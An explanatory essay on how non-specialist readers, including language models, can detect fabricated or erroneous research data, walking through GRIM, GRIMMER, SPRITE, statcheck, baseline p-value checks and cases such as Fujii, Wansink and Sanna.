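# Teaching AI systems to spot plausible fabrication in unfamiliar technical fields

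## What an outsider can and cannot judge in a technical claim

Research integrity, the study and policing of honesty in published research, includes finding papers with fabricated data, results or sources. People with no training in a paper's subject do much of this work. For example, a microbiologist inspects images from other branches of biology, and a statistician recalculates the averages in a nutrition trial. These readers usually cannot tell whether a paper's conclusion is true, but they can often tell whether its numbers, wording and references could have come from real work. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now have much the same task, because users give them documents from many fields and ask what to make of them.

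In the simplest case, a reader who does not know a field must decide how far to trust a confident technical claim, such as that a compound cut inflammation by 34% in a trial of 60 patients. That depends on what might be wrong with the claim.

### Fabrication, plausible nonsense and honest error

Fabrication means presenting made-up data, results or sources as real. A fabricated paper may be well written, and its conclusion may even be true, since someone inventing a result would sensibly choose one that readers already expect. But nobody did the work it reports, so the useful checks are whether anyone could have obtained the numbers by measuring something and whether the sources exist.

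Plausible nonsense is text that uses real technical words in a correct-looking structure but has no coherent meaning. An example is "we normalised the eigenvalue of the catalyst against its sampling rate". Each term is real, but an eigenvalue belongs to a matrix or a similar mathematical object, a sampling rate belongs to a recording, and a catalyst has neither. A reader with a dictionary can establish this in five minutes. Checks on data don't help here, because there may be no data. Text with garbled terminology does get published. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 20,000 conferences of the IEEE, an engineering society. It flagged 183 for an abnormal number of papers with "tortured phrases", the odd substitutes for standard terms that synonym-swapping software tends to produce. At least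 seven long-running conference series were flagged every year they met.

The common alternative to fabrication is honest error, such as a mistyped figure, a miscounted group or the wrong statistical test. Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, requested the underlying patient data for 68 clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. In six cases (9%), authors responded by reporting mistakes in their own manuscripts, with no other prompting.

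Errors of this kind can leave the same traces as fabrication. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average of whole-number data is arithmetically possible. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) notes that a paper may fail this test because of a reporting slip or because someone invented the figure. An outsider can therefore often show that something is wrong but can seldom show why. The rules of PubPeer, a website where researchers comment publicly on published papers, reflect this limit. Commenters must rely on publicly verifiable information and may not allege misconduct, according to *How to Cover Academic Research Fraud and Errors*, a guide from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

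### Why an outsider has a chance at all

When someone measures 60 patients, the data are consistent in many ways without anyone arranging it. Percentages correspond to whole numbers of patients, subgroups add up to the total, and taller patients tend to weigh more. Someone who invents data to fit a conclusion has to create all these regularities deliberately, and may miss the ones they don't think of.

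A reader who knows nothing about anaesthesia can still check some of the arithmetic in an anaesthesia trial. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes a manuscript that reported 32 rates, such as 26 of 100 participants with no nausea and 66 of 100 given one painkiller dose. All 32 numerators were even. If odd and even counts are equally likely and the rates are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. Rates in a real trial are somewhat related, which would make the coincidence less extreme. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, because counts from groups of 50 are always even when restated per hundred. A careful reader would therefore check the group sizes before drawing any conclusion.

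Relationships between measurements are harder to fake than single numbers. Hartgerink and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, asked psychology researchers to invent raw data for the Stroop task, a standard experiment on naming the colour of printed words, and compared 28 invented datasets with 21 presumably genuine ones. Tests of the correlations between variables, the spread of the data and the size of the effect ranged from fairly good to excellent at telling them apart. Tests of how often each digit appeared did no better than chance. Although the researchers knew their field, their invented data evidently reproduced only some of its regularities.

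A paper must also satisfy logical constraints: the abstract has to match the tables, and patients who dropped out cannot reappear in the final count. It must satisfy bibliographic constraints too, so each cited work has to exist and support the statement it is cited for. Eggleton (2026), in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it*, warns that language models can produce convincing references in seconds, some to works that do not exist and others to real works that do not support the claim. An outsider can check within a minute whether a cited work exists, but judging whether it supports the claim requires reading it and sometimes understanding it. Anyone can also notice an article that does not fit its journal, such as the one about roasting hazelnuts that Richardson and colleagues found in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

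The limits are severe, though. Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020, and found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials that had a spreadsheet of individual patients' data, but in only 6 (2%) of the 373 that didn't. This comparison exaggerates the difference the spreadsheets made, because at first Carlisle requested them only for trials that already looked suspicious. But across all submissions, the share in which Carlisle found false data also rose from 4% to 29% after March 2019, when the journal began routinely requesting data from the countries that sent it the most trials. One person made all these judgements, and the mix of submissions may have changed too, but such a large rise suggests that most of the false data had been invisible in the manuscripts.

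Even with the spreadsheets, Carlisle missed things. In one, he overlooked repeated runs of numbers until the paper's fourth revision, when the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. A paper that passes an outsider's checks therefore deserves only a little more trust. Some judgements still need a specialist, such as whether the method suits the question or whether a startling effect is a discovery. Crone compared retracted psychology papers with legitimate ones and found that unusually large effects separated the two groups better than three other statistical checks did. But recognising an unusually large effect requires knowing, or looking up, what is usual in that field.

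### Who does the checking, and what they are up against

Volunteer investigators, often called sleuths, do much of the most visible work. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who specialises in manipulated images, had prompted 1,069 retractions and 1,008 corrections by about 2023, according to GIJN. Journals also employ integrity staff. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report by the publishers' trade association STM on its own industry, puts some of these teams at more than 100 people. They run software on submissions and then decide by hand which warnings matter, and the report concedes that false positives remain a problem. Peer reviewers are specialists who assess a manuscript for a journal before publication, usually assuming that the authors did what they describe. Systematic reviewers, who work after publication, gather every trial on a question and often pool the results.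 They must decide whether each trial belongs in the pool, typically long after the raw data have become unavailable.

All of them now have to deal with paper mills, businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell authorship of them. Richardson and colleagues listed 32,786 suspected paper mill products and estimated that the number was doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole doubled every 15 years. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that the team could trace in a large publication index. Richardson and colleagues caution that the list contains only papers somebody has noticed, so part of the growth may reflect harder looking. They also report a consensus among experts that most paper mill products remain undetected. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) gives a broader estimate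 of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over the past 20 years.

Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", an authorship-for-sale scheme. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers.

Mass production helps investigators detect fabricated papers, because papers from the same mill share images, phrases and templates. But a reader can see these similarities only by comparing many papers, not by examining one.

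### How often a warning is right

A *signal* is a checkable feature of a text that is more common in fabricated work than in genuine work. How much a signal should raise a reader's suspicion depends on a few rates, which are easiest to see in a hypothetical batch of 1,000 papers.

| | Fabricated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the paper | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Check does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
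| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of items that are fabricated before any check, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The *detection rate* is the share of fabricated or flawed items that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. The *likelihood ratio* is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here it is 8, so the check flags fabricated or flawed items at 8 times the rate of sound ones.

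Only 40 of the 135 flagged papers, about 30%, are fabricated, even though the check sounds good. Odds give the same answer. Before the check, the odds of fabrication are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, or 8 chances in 27.

Everything then hangs on the base rate, and nobody knows it. Retraction Watch's *1 in 7 scientific papers is fake* sets an older finding, that about 2% of scientists admit to having faked or altered data at least once, beside an estimate by the sleuth James Heathers that one paper in seven is at least partly fake. Heathers averaged 12 existing studies to get there and calls the exercise "wildly nonsystematic". *How to fight fake papers* cites figures from 0.01% (the share of 2019 papers that journals retracted as paper mill products) to 46% (the highest rate of fake submissions at any journal). Some of this spread is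 real disagreement. Much of it comes from counting different things: people or papers, submissions or publications, suspicions or proven cases. Retractions are a poor substitute, since estimates of how many of them involve fraud run from 20% to 94%, according to *Can I trust this paper?*

The base rate also varies between closely related subfields. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, against a peak of about 4% for papers on long noncoding RNAs, another topic in RNA biology. If those were the true base rates, the check in the table would be right for fewer than 1 in 100 of the CRISPR papers it flagged and about 1 in 4 of the flagged papers on long noncoding RNAs. An outsider who does not know which subfields paper mills favour will misread the same warning in both subfields.

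Real checks can be much worse than the imaginary one. Healthed's *Scientific fraud is rising, and automated systems won't stop it* describes a screening tool that flagged papers whose authors combined a private email address with a hospital affiliation. It flagged 44% of genuine papers. Even if it had caught every fake, its likelihood ratio would have been at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3. In the batch above, it would have flagged 418 sound papers.

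### Language models as outsiders

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Further training shapes how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry or medicine by the end of this process is in its weights. An *in-context claim* is one the model reads afterwards in its prompt, for example in a document someone supplies or a page it retrieves from the web.

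A claim that appears in thousands of training texts usually appears beside its rivals and corrections, whereas a claim in the model's context may be the only statement on its subject that the model ever receives. On established topics the model is hardly an outsider, because it has trained on more of the literature than any person could read. When a claim is new, obscure or invented (as with the made-up disease bixonimania), the model's training gives it little to compare the claim with directly, so it has to fall back on the kind of checks an integrity investigator would use.

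A human reviewer can decline a manuscript from an unfamiliar field, but a public chatbot may receive an oncology abstract, a battery patent and a soil survey within the same second. Most of the people sending them cannot check the answer, and the developer cannot have a specialist check each conversation. If the model tends to distrust unusual but true results, it will do so for every user who brings one. The claims it receives are also often incomplete. A clinical guideline that cites a paper mill's trial may repeat the conclusion but omit the tables, which contain most of the numbers an outsider could have checked.

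## Checking whether the reported numbers are possible

A reader can start by using arithmetic to look for combinations of numbers in a paper's tables that no set of measurements could produce. This requires no knowledge of the field. Investigators have four main checks: GRIM for averages, GRIMMER for the spread around an average, SPRITE for the data behind both, and the recalculation of p-values, which the program statcheck automates.

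### Averages and percentages

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, illustrate their check with an invented study in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The study gives the mean (average) rating as 5.19. The reader tests it in four steps:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of answers: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Round to the nearest whole number, 145, because 28 whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number.
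3. Divide back and round to two decimals: 145/28 = 5.18.
4. Compare the result with the reported mean.

The two don't match, and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.21. No set of 28 ratings has a mean of 5.19.

GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means, where granularity is the size of the steps in which a mean can move. With 28 answers the step is 1/28, or about 0.036. Two decimal places allow 100 endings, from .00 to .99, but 28 answers can produce only 28 of them. For N answers, when N is below 100, about 1 − N/100 of two-decimal means are impossible, and this is also the chance that the test catches a mean somebody made up at random. It is 90% for 10 people, 50% for 50 and 1% for 99. The test catches nothing from 100 answers upwards, although a large study often reports means for smaller groups within it. Checking several means also helps. With 75 people, a single mistyped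 mean has a 75% chance of looking possible, but the chance that six of them all look possible is only 18%.

The test loses power quickly when each score combines several questions. If the 28 students each answered four questions, the mean of all their answers would be a sum of whole numbers divided by 112, so possible means would be 1/112 apart. A mean of 5.19 is then possible, since 581/112 rounds to 5.19, and so is every other two-decimal ending. For N people, L questions and D decimal places, the share of decimal endings that are impossible is 1 − (N × L)/10^D, or zero if that is negative.

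Percentages are easier to test than means. A percentage with one decimal place is a proportion with three, so GRIM works on samples of almost 1,000. As an exercise, Brown and Heathers ask readers to check a report of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%. The claim that 34% of 60 patients improved is also impossible, since 20 patients are 33% and 21 are 35%. But GRIM can't test a claim that inflammation fell by 34% in 60 patients, because inflammation isn't a count.

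When a number fails, either the paper contains a mistake or the reader has misunderstood what the number describes. Missing answers are a common cause. If one of the 28 students skipped the question, the correct divisor is 27, and 140/27 is 5.19. A careful reader will therefore try slightly smaller samples, although this weakens the check. Of the 72 endings that are impossible with 28 answers, 46 are possible with 27, 26 or 25, so allowing for up to three missing students would let through nearly two-thirds of the made-up means that had failed.

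When a paper gives only the total sample size, the reader must also guess the group sizes. The *GRIM* guide from scrutiny, free software for these checks, describes a study of 40 people in two groups with means of 5.3 and 4.71. Two groups of 20 cannot produce 4.71, but groups of 17 and 23 can produce both means.

Rounding also causes some failures. In one case Brown and Heathers investigated, the author's software displayed 8.4448 as 8.445, and the author then rounded that to 8.45 instead of 8.44. Programs differ in whether they round an exact half up or down, so Brown and Heathers accept either.

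To see how often published numbers fail the GRIM test, Brown and Heathers searched three leading psychology journals for recent articles containing the word "Likert", a common type of rating scale. They examined 260 articles, but only 71 contained numbers that GRIM could usefully test. Of those 71, 36 had at least one apparently impossible mean or percentage, and 16 had several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems, and obtained the data or enough detail to check in nine cases.

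All nine articles contained at least one real reporting error. Many of the problems came from wrong sample sizes, often because researchers had excluded participants without adjusting the reported count. In one article, a spreadsheet formula had selected the wrong cells, so one group's mean and standard deviation were included as data points in the next group's results. Another author had copied the wrong numbers from a statistics program. Brown and Heathers themselves misread a multi-question score as a single question in one article, though that article had other errors.

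They report no invented data among the nine. That is only mildly reassuring, because the other 12 requests produced nothing usable, and authors who invented their data have good reason not to send it.

These results limit how strong a GRIM failure can be as evidence of fabrication. If nearly all of the 71 articles were honest, about half of honest, testable articles contain an apparently impossible number. The likelihood ratio for fabrication then cannot be much above 2, even if every fabricated article fails. For articles with several impossible numbers, the maximum is a little over 4.

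### Standard deviations

Papers usually report a standard deviation beside each mean to show how widely the individual values spread around it. For whole-number data, the standard deviation, like the mean, can take only certain values at a given sample size. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, had a computer list the possible values for each sample size. A later version by Aurélien Allard, explained in scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics*, replaces the lists with a short calculation.

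Suppose that 10 people give whole-number ratings with a mean of 3.00. Their ratings must add up to 30. If the reader could square each rating and add up the squares, the result, known as the sum of squares, would also be a whole number. It is tied to the standard deviation (SD) by a formula:

sum of squares = (N − 1) × SD² + sum²/N

Here the sum of squares is 9 × SD² + 90. The square of a whole number is odd if the number is odd and even if it is even, so ratings with an even total always have an even sum of squares. These ratings add up to 30, so their sum of squares must be even. The SD is rounded, so a reported 1.20 could be anything from 1.195 to 1.205.

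| Reported SD | Range for the sum of squares | Whole number in the range | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 101.80 to 102.01 | 102, even | Yes |
| 1.20 | 102.85 to 103.07 | 103, odd | No |
| 1.22 | 103.29 to 103.51 | None | No |
| 1.25 | 103.95 to 104.18 | 104, even | Yes |

No two-decimal value between 1.15 and 1.25 is possible. When a mean is reported to fewer decimals, there are more possible totals to check. In scrutiny's example, 25 people have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 2.05. Their ratings could add up to 64, 65 or 66, and all three totals fail the odd-even rule.

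GRIMMER can catch errors in samples that are nearly too large for GRIM. With 99 people, GRIM catches only 1% of made-up means. But when Anaya simulated pairs of means and standard deviations that had already passed GRIM, 56% of those with standard deviations below 1 were still impossible at that sample size. With standard deviations above 2, GRIMMER caught nothing in samples of 51 or more. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and taking a square root moves large values closer together, so rounding hides the gaps between them.

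Correct numbers can fail GRIMMER for the same reasons they fail GRIM, and also because there are two formulas for the standard deviation. Most software divides by N − 1, but some divides by N. The ten ratings with a standard deviation of 1.25 have one of 1.18 when dividing by N, and that value would fail GRIMMER if the reader assumed N − 1. The number of questions that make up a score also matters. The scrutiny guide lists six correct pairs of means and standard deviations from a three-question scale, and half of them fail if the reader treats the scale as a single question.

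### Rebuilding the data

GRIM and GRIMMER do not use a scale's endpoints, which limit both the mean and the spread of the answers. If 40 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5 and their mean is 4.50, the answers are most spread out when 35 people choose 5 and five choose 1. The standard deviation is then 1.34, so a reported value of 1.60 must be wrong.

*Recovering data from summary statistics*, by Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, introduced SPRITE, a program that uses these limits to reconstruct datasets that could have produced a paper's reported numbers. It needs the mean, the standard deviation, the sample size, and the lowest and highest possible values. The program starts with a random set of values that has the right mean. It then raises one value and lowers another by the same amount, which changes the spread but not the mean. It repeats this step to bring the standard deviation closer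 to the reported one, and stops when the two match or it reaches a limit on attempts. Further runs produce other solutions, which the reader can compare as bar charts.

Heathers and colleagues applied the method to three papers by the food researcher Brian Wansink and co-authors. One of them could be checked by hand. It reported that 401 men gave steak or beef a mean rating of 3.2 out of 5 as a comfort food, and that 77% of them rated it 4 or 5. The mean would be lowest if 77% chose 4 and everyone else chose 1, which gives 0.77 × 4 + 0.23 × 1 = 3.31. Even if the 77% was rounded up from 76.5%, the lowest possible mean would be about 3.30, so at least one of the two published figures is wrong.

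SPRITE more often shows that the numbers are possible but imply strange data. In a study of school lunches, 45 children took a mean of 19.4 carrots each, with a standard deviation of 19.9. SPRITE could reproduce these figures only if some children took about 40 carrots, and with the maximum set near 40, almost every child took either about 40 or none. A later correction explained that these were "matchstick" carrots, each a quarter of a whole one, which makes 40 believable. The correction also changed the means, two of the group sizes and the description of the children, who were 3 to 5 years old, not 8 to 11. Suspicion about the carrots had therefore led investigators to a paper with many other faults. The journal eventually retracted it, citing a problem with its funding attribution.

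The third paper was about soup bowls that secretly refilled themselves. The 23 people with normal bowls estimated that they had eaten 8.2 ounces on average, and nine of them estimated 16 ounces or more. Those nine account for at least 144 of the group's total of about 189 ounces, which leaves an average of at most about 3 ounces for the other 14 people. Such data are possible, and judging whether they are too odd to believe requires different tests, designed to detect improbable data.

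SPRITE searches at random, so a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists. Heathers and colleagues recommend confirming the result with CORVIDS, a slower program that finds every solution. The ecosyste.ms software listing for *unsum* describes CLOSURE, a newer and faster program that also finds every solution. If CLOSURE finds no dataset that matches the reported numbers, they cannot all be correct.

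### Recalculating p-values

Many papers support their claims with statistical tests. A t-test, for example, compares the means of two groups. It produces a number, t, which is larger when the means are further apart relative to the scatter within the groups. It also produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if chance alone were at work. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05.

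Calculating p from t requires only the degrees of freedom, which in a simple comparison of two groups equal the number of people minus 2, so anyone can check a reported p-value with a free online calculator. A study of 30 people that reports t(28) = 2.20 should report p = .036. If it reports p = .01 instead, something is wrong, because that p-value would require a t of about 2.76.

A mismatch often has an innocent cause:

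- **Rounding.** A reported t(28) of 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which allows p-values from .0498 to .0613.
- **One-sided tests.** A researcher who tests for a difference in only one direction can properly halve the p-value, here from .036 to .018.
- **Corrections.** Researchers who run several tests should allow for the extra chances of a fluke, and one common method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With three tests, .036 becomes .11.
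- **Typing.** A misplaced decimal point in the test result makes a correct p-value look badly wrong.

Recalculating t can also help explain a failed GRIM test. Brown and Heathers imagine two groups of 44 people with means of 5.36 and 4.77 and a correct t of 2.31. If the author mistypes the first mean as 5.63, it becomes impossible, and the printed means imply a t of 3.36. The mismatch with the printed 2.31 suggests a slip made after the analysis. If the printed t matches the impossible mean, somebody may have calculated it from an invented figure. But a multi-question score that the reader has mistaken for a single question would look the same, so the reader should rule that out first.

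statcheck does the recalculation for whole articles. It converts an article to plain text and searches for test results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA). It then recalculates each p-value and flags any mismatch that rounding can't explain. If the article mentions one-sided tests anywhere, it also accepts p-values that would be right for such a test.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It could read results in 16,695 of them, for a total of 258,105 p-values. About 9.7% of the p-values didn't match their tests, and 1.4% had errors that moved the result across the .05 line. Because articles typically contained about 11 such results, 49.6% of the articles with readable results had at least one mismatch, and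 12.9% had one that changed whether a result was significant. A mismatch therefore does little to identify fabrication, since about half of ordinary articles have one.

Errors were more common among results presented as significant, of which 1.56% were on the wrong side of the significance threshold, than among those presented as non-significant, of which 0.97% were. Some authors may have rounded in their own favour. Nuijten and colleagues also suggest that authors may check welcome results less carefully, or that journals may prefer to publish results wrongly reported as significant.

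### The dispute over statcheck's own errors

The reliability of statcheck's flags became contentious in 2016, after its reports on individual papers appeared on PubPeer. In *Statcheck response* (2016), the developers answered critics who complained that the program's error rates were unknown and that public false alarms could damage reputations. Schmidt objected in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that the program can't handle corrected p-values, so it tends to flag researchers who followed good practice.

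The developers then measured its accuracy. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) reports that the program detected 85.3% to 100% of real mismatches, with a false-alarm rate of 0% to 4%, depending on the settings and assumptions. Corrections were more common than the developers first estimated, but did not account for the high number of mismatches in psychology. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, puts the program's overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%. Schmidt recalculated the rates from the developers' data and found that it detected only 52% of real mismatches.

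Even with the high overall accuracy its developers report, statcheck can raise many false alarms, because most published results are right. In an earlier study of 49 articles, people checking by hand found that 4.3% of the results were wrong. At that rate, 43 of every 1,000 results would be wrong and 957 right. On the least favourable of the developers' figures, statcheck would flag 37 of the wrong results and 38 of the right ones. It would classify about 96% of all results correctly, but about half of its flags would be false alarms.

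The gap between the detection rates probably depends on what counts as a miss. When Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on the same 49 articles, it read only 67.5% of the results that people had found by hand, so it couldn't flag errors in the rest.

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker for statistical results*, shows that small changes in formatting can hide a result from the program. Böschen ran it on 187 short made-up results. Statcheck overlooked a result when a semicolon replaced a comma, or when another statistic appeared between t and p. It also misread unfamiliar statistics. In one set, labelled with the letters of the alphabet, it recognised 46 results and wrongly treated 43 of them as chi-square tests, a common test for counts. Böschen chose these examples to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how often the program fails on real papers.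 Still, a clean report from statcheck is worth little until the reader has confirmed which results it detected. A flag is a reason to redo the calculation by hand.

The program has better support as an aid to authors and editors. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* covers more than 7,000 articles in four psychology journals. Mismatches fell more steeply at the two journals that ran statcheck during peer review than at two similar ones that didn't. This was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at those journals may have contributed.

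Wider use of these checks will also give fabricators a chance to correct impossible numbers before anyone sees them. Anaya suggests that journals ask for the raw data when a submission has many such errors, instead of letting the authors fix them. Even then, someone who invents a complete spreadsheet and calculates the means, standard deviations and p-values from it will pass every check described here. That takes more work than making up a few averages, and it leaves a full set of invented data for investigators to examine.

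## Checking for data and images that are too regular or repeated

Numbers can pass every arithmetic check and still be hard to believe. Real measurements vary by chance, while people who invent data often include too little variation, or copy numbers and images they already have. To judge a suspicious pattern, a reader has to work out how often honest data would show it. The reader also has to consider how many papers someone searched to find it, because a pattern that chance produces in one honest trial in 1,000 will turn up in about five of 5,000 honest trials.

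### Groups that match too well

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment. The first table of the paper usually compares the groups before treatment starts, on measures such as age and weight. Any differences at that point are due to chance, so the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about half below .5, a tenth below .1 and a tenth above .9. P-values range from near 0 when the groups are very different to near 1 when they are almost identical.

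Somebody who invents a trial wants the groups to look alike, and may not realise that each pair of invented means implies a p-value. Brown (2017), in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, gives the example of two groups of 100 people with mean ages of 43.31 and 42.74. With standard deviations of about 8.6, the p-value is .64, which is unremarkable. But suppose that ten baseline comparisons gave .95, .84, .43, .75, .92, .87, .83, .79, .78 and .84. Carlisle's method combines them into one result:

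1. Convert each p-value to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. A p-value of .5 becomes 0, .95 becomes 1.64 and .43 becomes −0.18.
2. Add up the z-scores, which gives 9.19.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of comparisons: 9.19/3.16 = 2.91.
4. Look up how often chance alone would give a score at least that high. Here it is .0018, or about 1 in 550.

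A score far below zero would mean the groups were too different. In his own papers, Carlisle first subtracts each p-value from 1, which reverses the scale.

The method grew out of doubts about one researcher. As Carlisle recounts in *Can we trust the data?* (2024), he took over a review of drugs for nausea after surgery in 2003 and included 737 trials, 68 of them by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. The groups in Fujii's trials often had identical rates of side effects. In one trial, 3 of 40 patients had a headache in the placebo group and in each of two drug groups. Peter Kranke, a German anaesthetist, had pointed out this pattern in a letter in 2000, but nobody had investigated.

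In 2010 Carlisle urged the editor of *Anaesthesia* to look into Fujii's work, and the editor suggested that Carlisle do it himself. The baseline p-values in Fujii's trials were so unevenly spread that Carlisle put the chance of such a result at less than 1 in 10³³. An investigation followed, and journals retracted 172 of Fujii's papers. A corrected version of the calculation later halved the number of Fujii trials with the most extreme results, but the conclusion stayed the same.

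### Objections to the baseline method

The calculation assumes that the baseline measures are independent, and they rarely are. Heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so two groups that happen to be alike in weight will often be alike in blood pressure too. Counting these as two separate coincidences exaggerates the evidence.

Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, show how much this can matter, using a Fujii study of 24 dogs in three groups of eight. These are five of its eight baseline measures, with standard deviations in brackets:

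| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 141 (15) | 143 (10) | 140 (12) |
| Mean arterial pressure | 130 (15) | 132 (12) | 131 (11) |
| Right atrial pressure | 5 (2) | 5 (2) | 5 (2) |
| Mean pulmonary artery pressure | 12 (2) | 12 (2) | 12 (2) |
| Cardiac output | 2.2 (0.5) | 2.2 (0.4) | 2.3 (0.4) |

Proschan and Shaw compared the first two groups. If the eight measures were independent, groups this similar would occur in about 1 in 100,000 honest studies. The chance would rise to about 1 in 180 if every pair of measures had a correlation of .9, and to 14% if the correlation were perfect. They consider .9 unrealistically high, so they think the table justified further investigation.

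Rounding weakens the case a little more. The table rounds pressures to whole numbers, so two means printed as 5 could differ by almost 1, which is half a standard deviation. When means are imprecise, Carlisle simulates the p-value and keeps whichever calculation gives a result closest to .5.

Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, concludes that nobody should use baseline p-values to check randomisation, because in his simulations of honest comparisons they were unevenly spread when the data were correlated, heavily skewed or yes-or-no answers. But Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, cite later simulations in which skewed data made little difference. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* compares suspect p-values with those from a large collection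 of authentic trials instead of assuming an even spread.

The objections matter less when the same pattern appears in many trials. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, discuss 33 trials by another research group, whose leader admitted fraud. Of 513 baseline p-values, 52% were above .8, when 20% should have been, and only 6% were below .2. Betensky and Chiou simulated honest trials of the same sizes and found that correlations of .4 among baseline measures could raise the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 15%. They therefore argue that the original analysis was reliable only if the measures were uncorrelated.

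That seems too strong for such a lopsided result. Correlation makes the p-values within a trial cluster, but those clusters should fall near 0 about as often as near 1, so they should roughly balance over many trials. Even if all the measures in each trial gave the same p-value, leaving only 33 independent results, the chance that 17 or more would exceed .8 is about 1 in 18,000. This rough figure ignores rounding and yes-or-no measures, which can push p-values from genuine data towards 1.

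A single flagged trial is much harder to interpret. In 2017 Carlisle published an analysis of 5,087 trials, and Brown examined three from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that ranked among the more suspicious. Each had a possible innocent explanation. In one, Carlisle had counted three liver scores as separate measures, although the first was the sum of the other two. In another, changing one group's mean IQ from 92 to 103 would make the table match its printed p-value, which suggests a typing error. The third appeared to label standard deviations as standard errors, which are standard deviations divided by the square root of the sample size. Carlisle followed the label and converted them to standard deviations, which gave a figure of about 80 years for the patients' ages.

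The journal also investigated PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet whose baseline p-value was below 1 in 10²¹, and retracted the paper. Carlisle says that, among the cases of false data he had found earlier, this was the only one not caused by deceit. A tiny p-value can rule out chance as the explanation, but it can't show whether the cause was fraud or a badly run trial.

Klang and Olsson applied the method to 568 trials from many fields. The groups were too similar in 7.9% of the trials and too different in 18.3%, compared with the 5% expected by chance for each. If all the measures within each trial had correlations of .4, the share with groups that were too similar would fall to 3.3%, so correlation could explain that whole excess. The share with groups that were too different would fall only to 13.7%. But Brown points out that groups that differ too much are weaker evidence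 of fabrication, because a fabricator has little reason to invent a difference that might attract a reviewer's attention.

### Averages and spreads that are too alike

Similar reasoning works for experiments without a baseline table. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) examined a psychology paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues. In one experiment, three groups of 15 people poured hot sauce for somebody else to eat. The group means differed widely, at about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the standard deviations were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

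Standard deviations vary by chance, as means do. For data that follow a bell curve, the typical error in a standard deviation is about SD/√(2n), where n is the group size. Here that is 25.11/√30, or 4.58 grams, but the standard deviation of the three reported standard deviations was only 0.54 grams.

To find out how unusual this was, Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing each group's data from a bell curve with the reported mean and the same spread for every group. Assuming equal spreads favoured the authors, because real groups would probably differ more. Only 1.3% of the simulations gave standard deviations as similar as the published ones. When he simulated the paper's three experiments together, only 15 of 100,000 simulations did.

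Simonsohn noticed that the standard deviations were similar before he tested them, which makes any p-value look stronger than it is. He therefore checked comparable experiments by other researchers and found that their standard deviations varied far more. He also checked two other papers by Sanna and colleagues and found the same unusual similarity. He then obtained the raw data, which ruled out a reporting error. The gap between the largest and smallest values was also nearly constant across groups, at 76, 76 and 74 in one experiment.

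In a paper by Dirk Smeesters and a colleague, the group means were too similar. Twelve groups of about 14 people answered general knowledge questions, and the authors predicted that six groups would do well and six badly. The six low means ranged only from 9.07 to 9.78, although chance alone should have scattered them by about 0.75 on either side of their average. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced means as similar as those in the paper. Smeesters suggested that he might have marked two questions wrongly, but Simonsohn replied that marking errors add variation.

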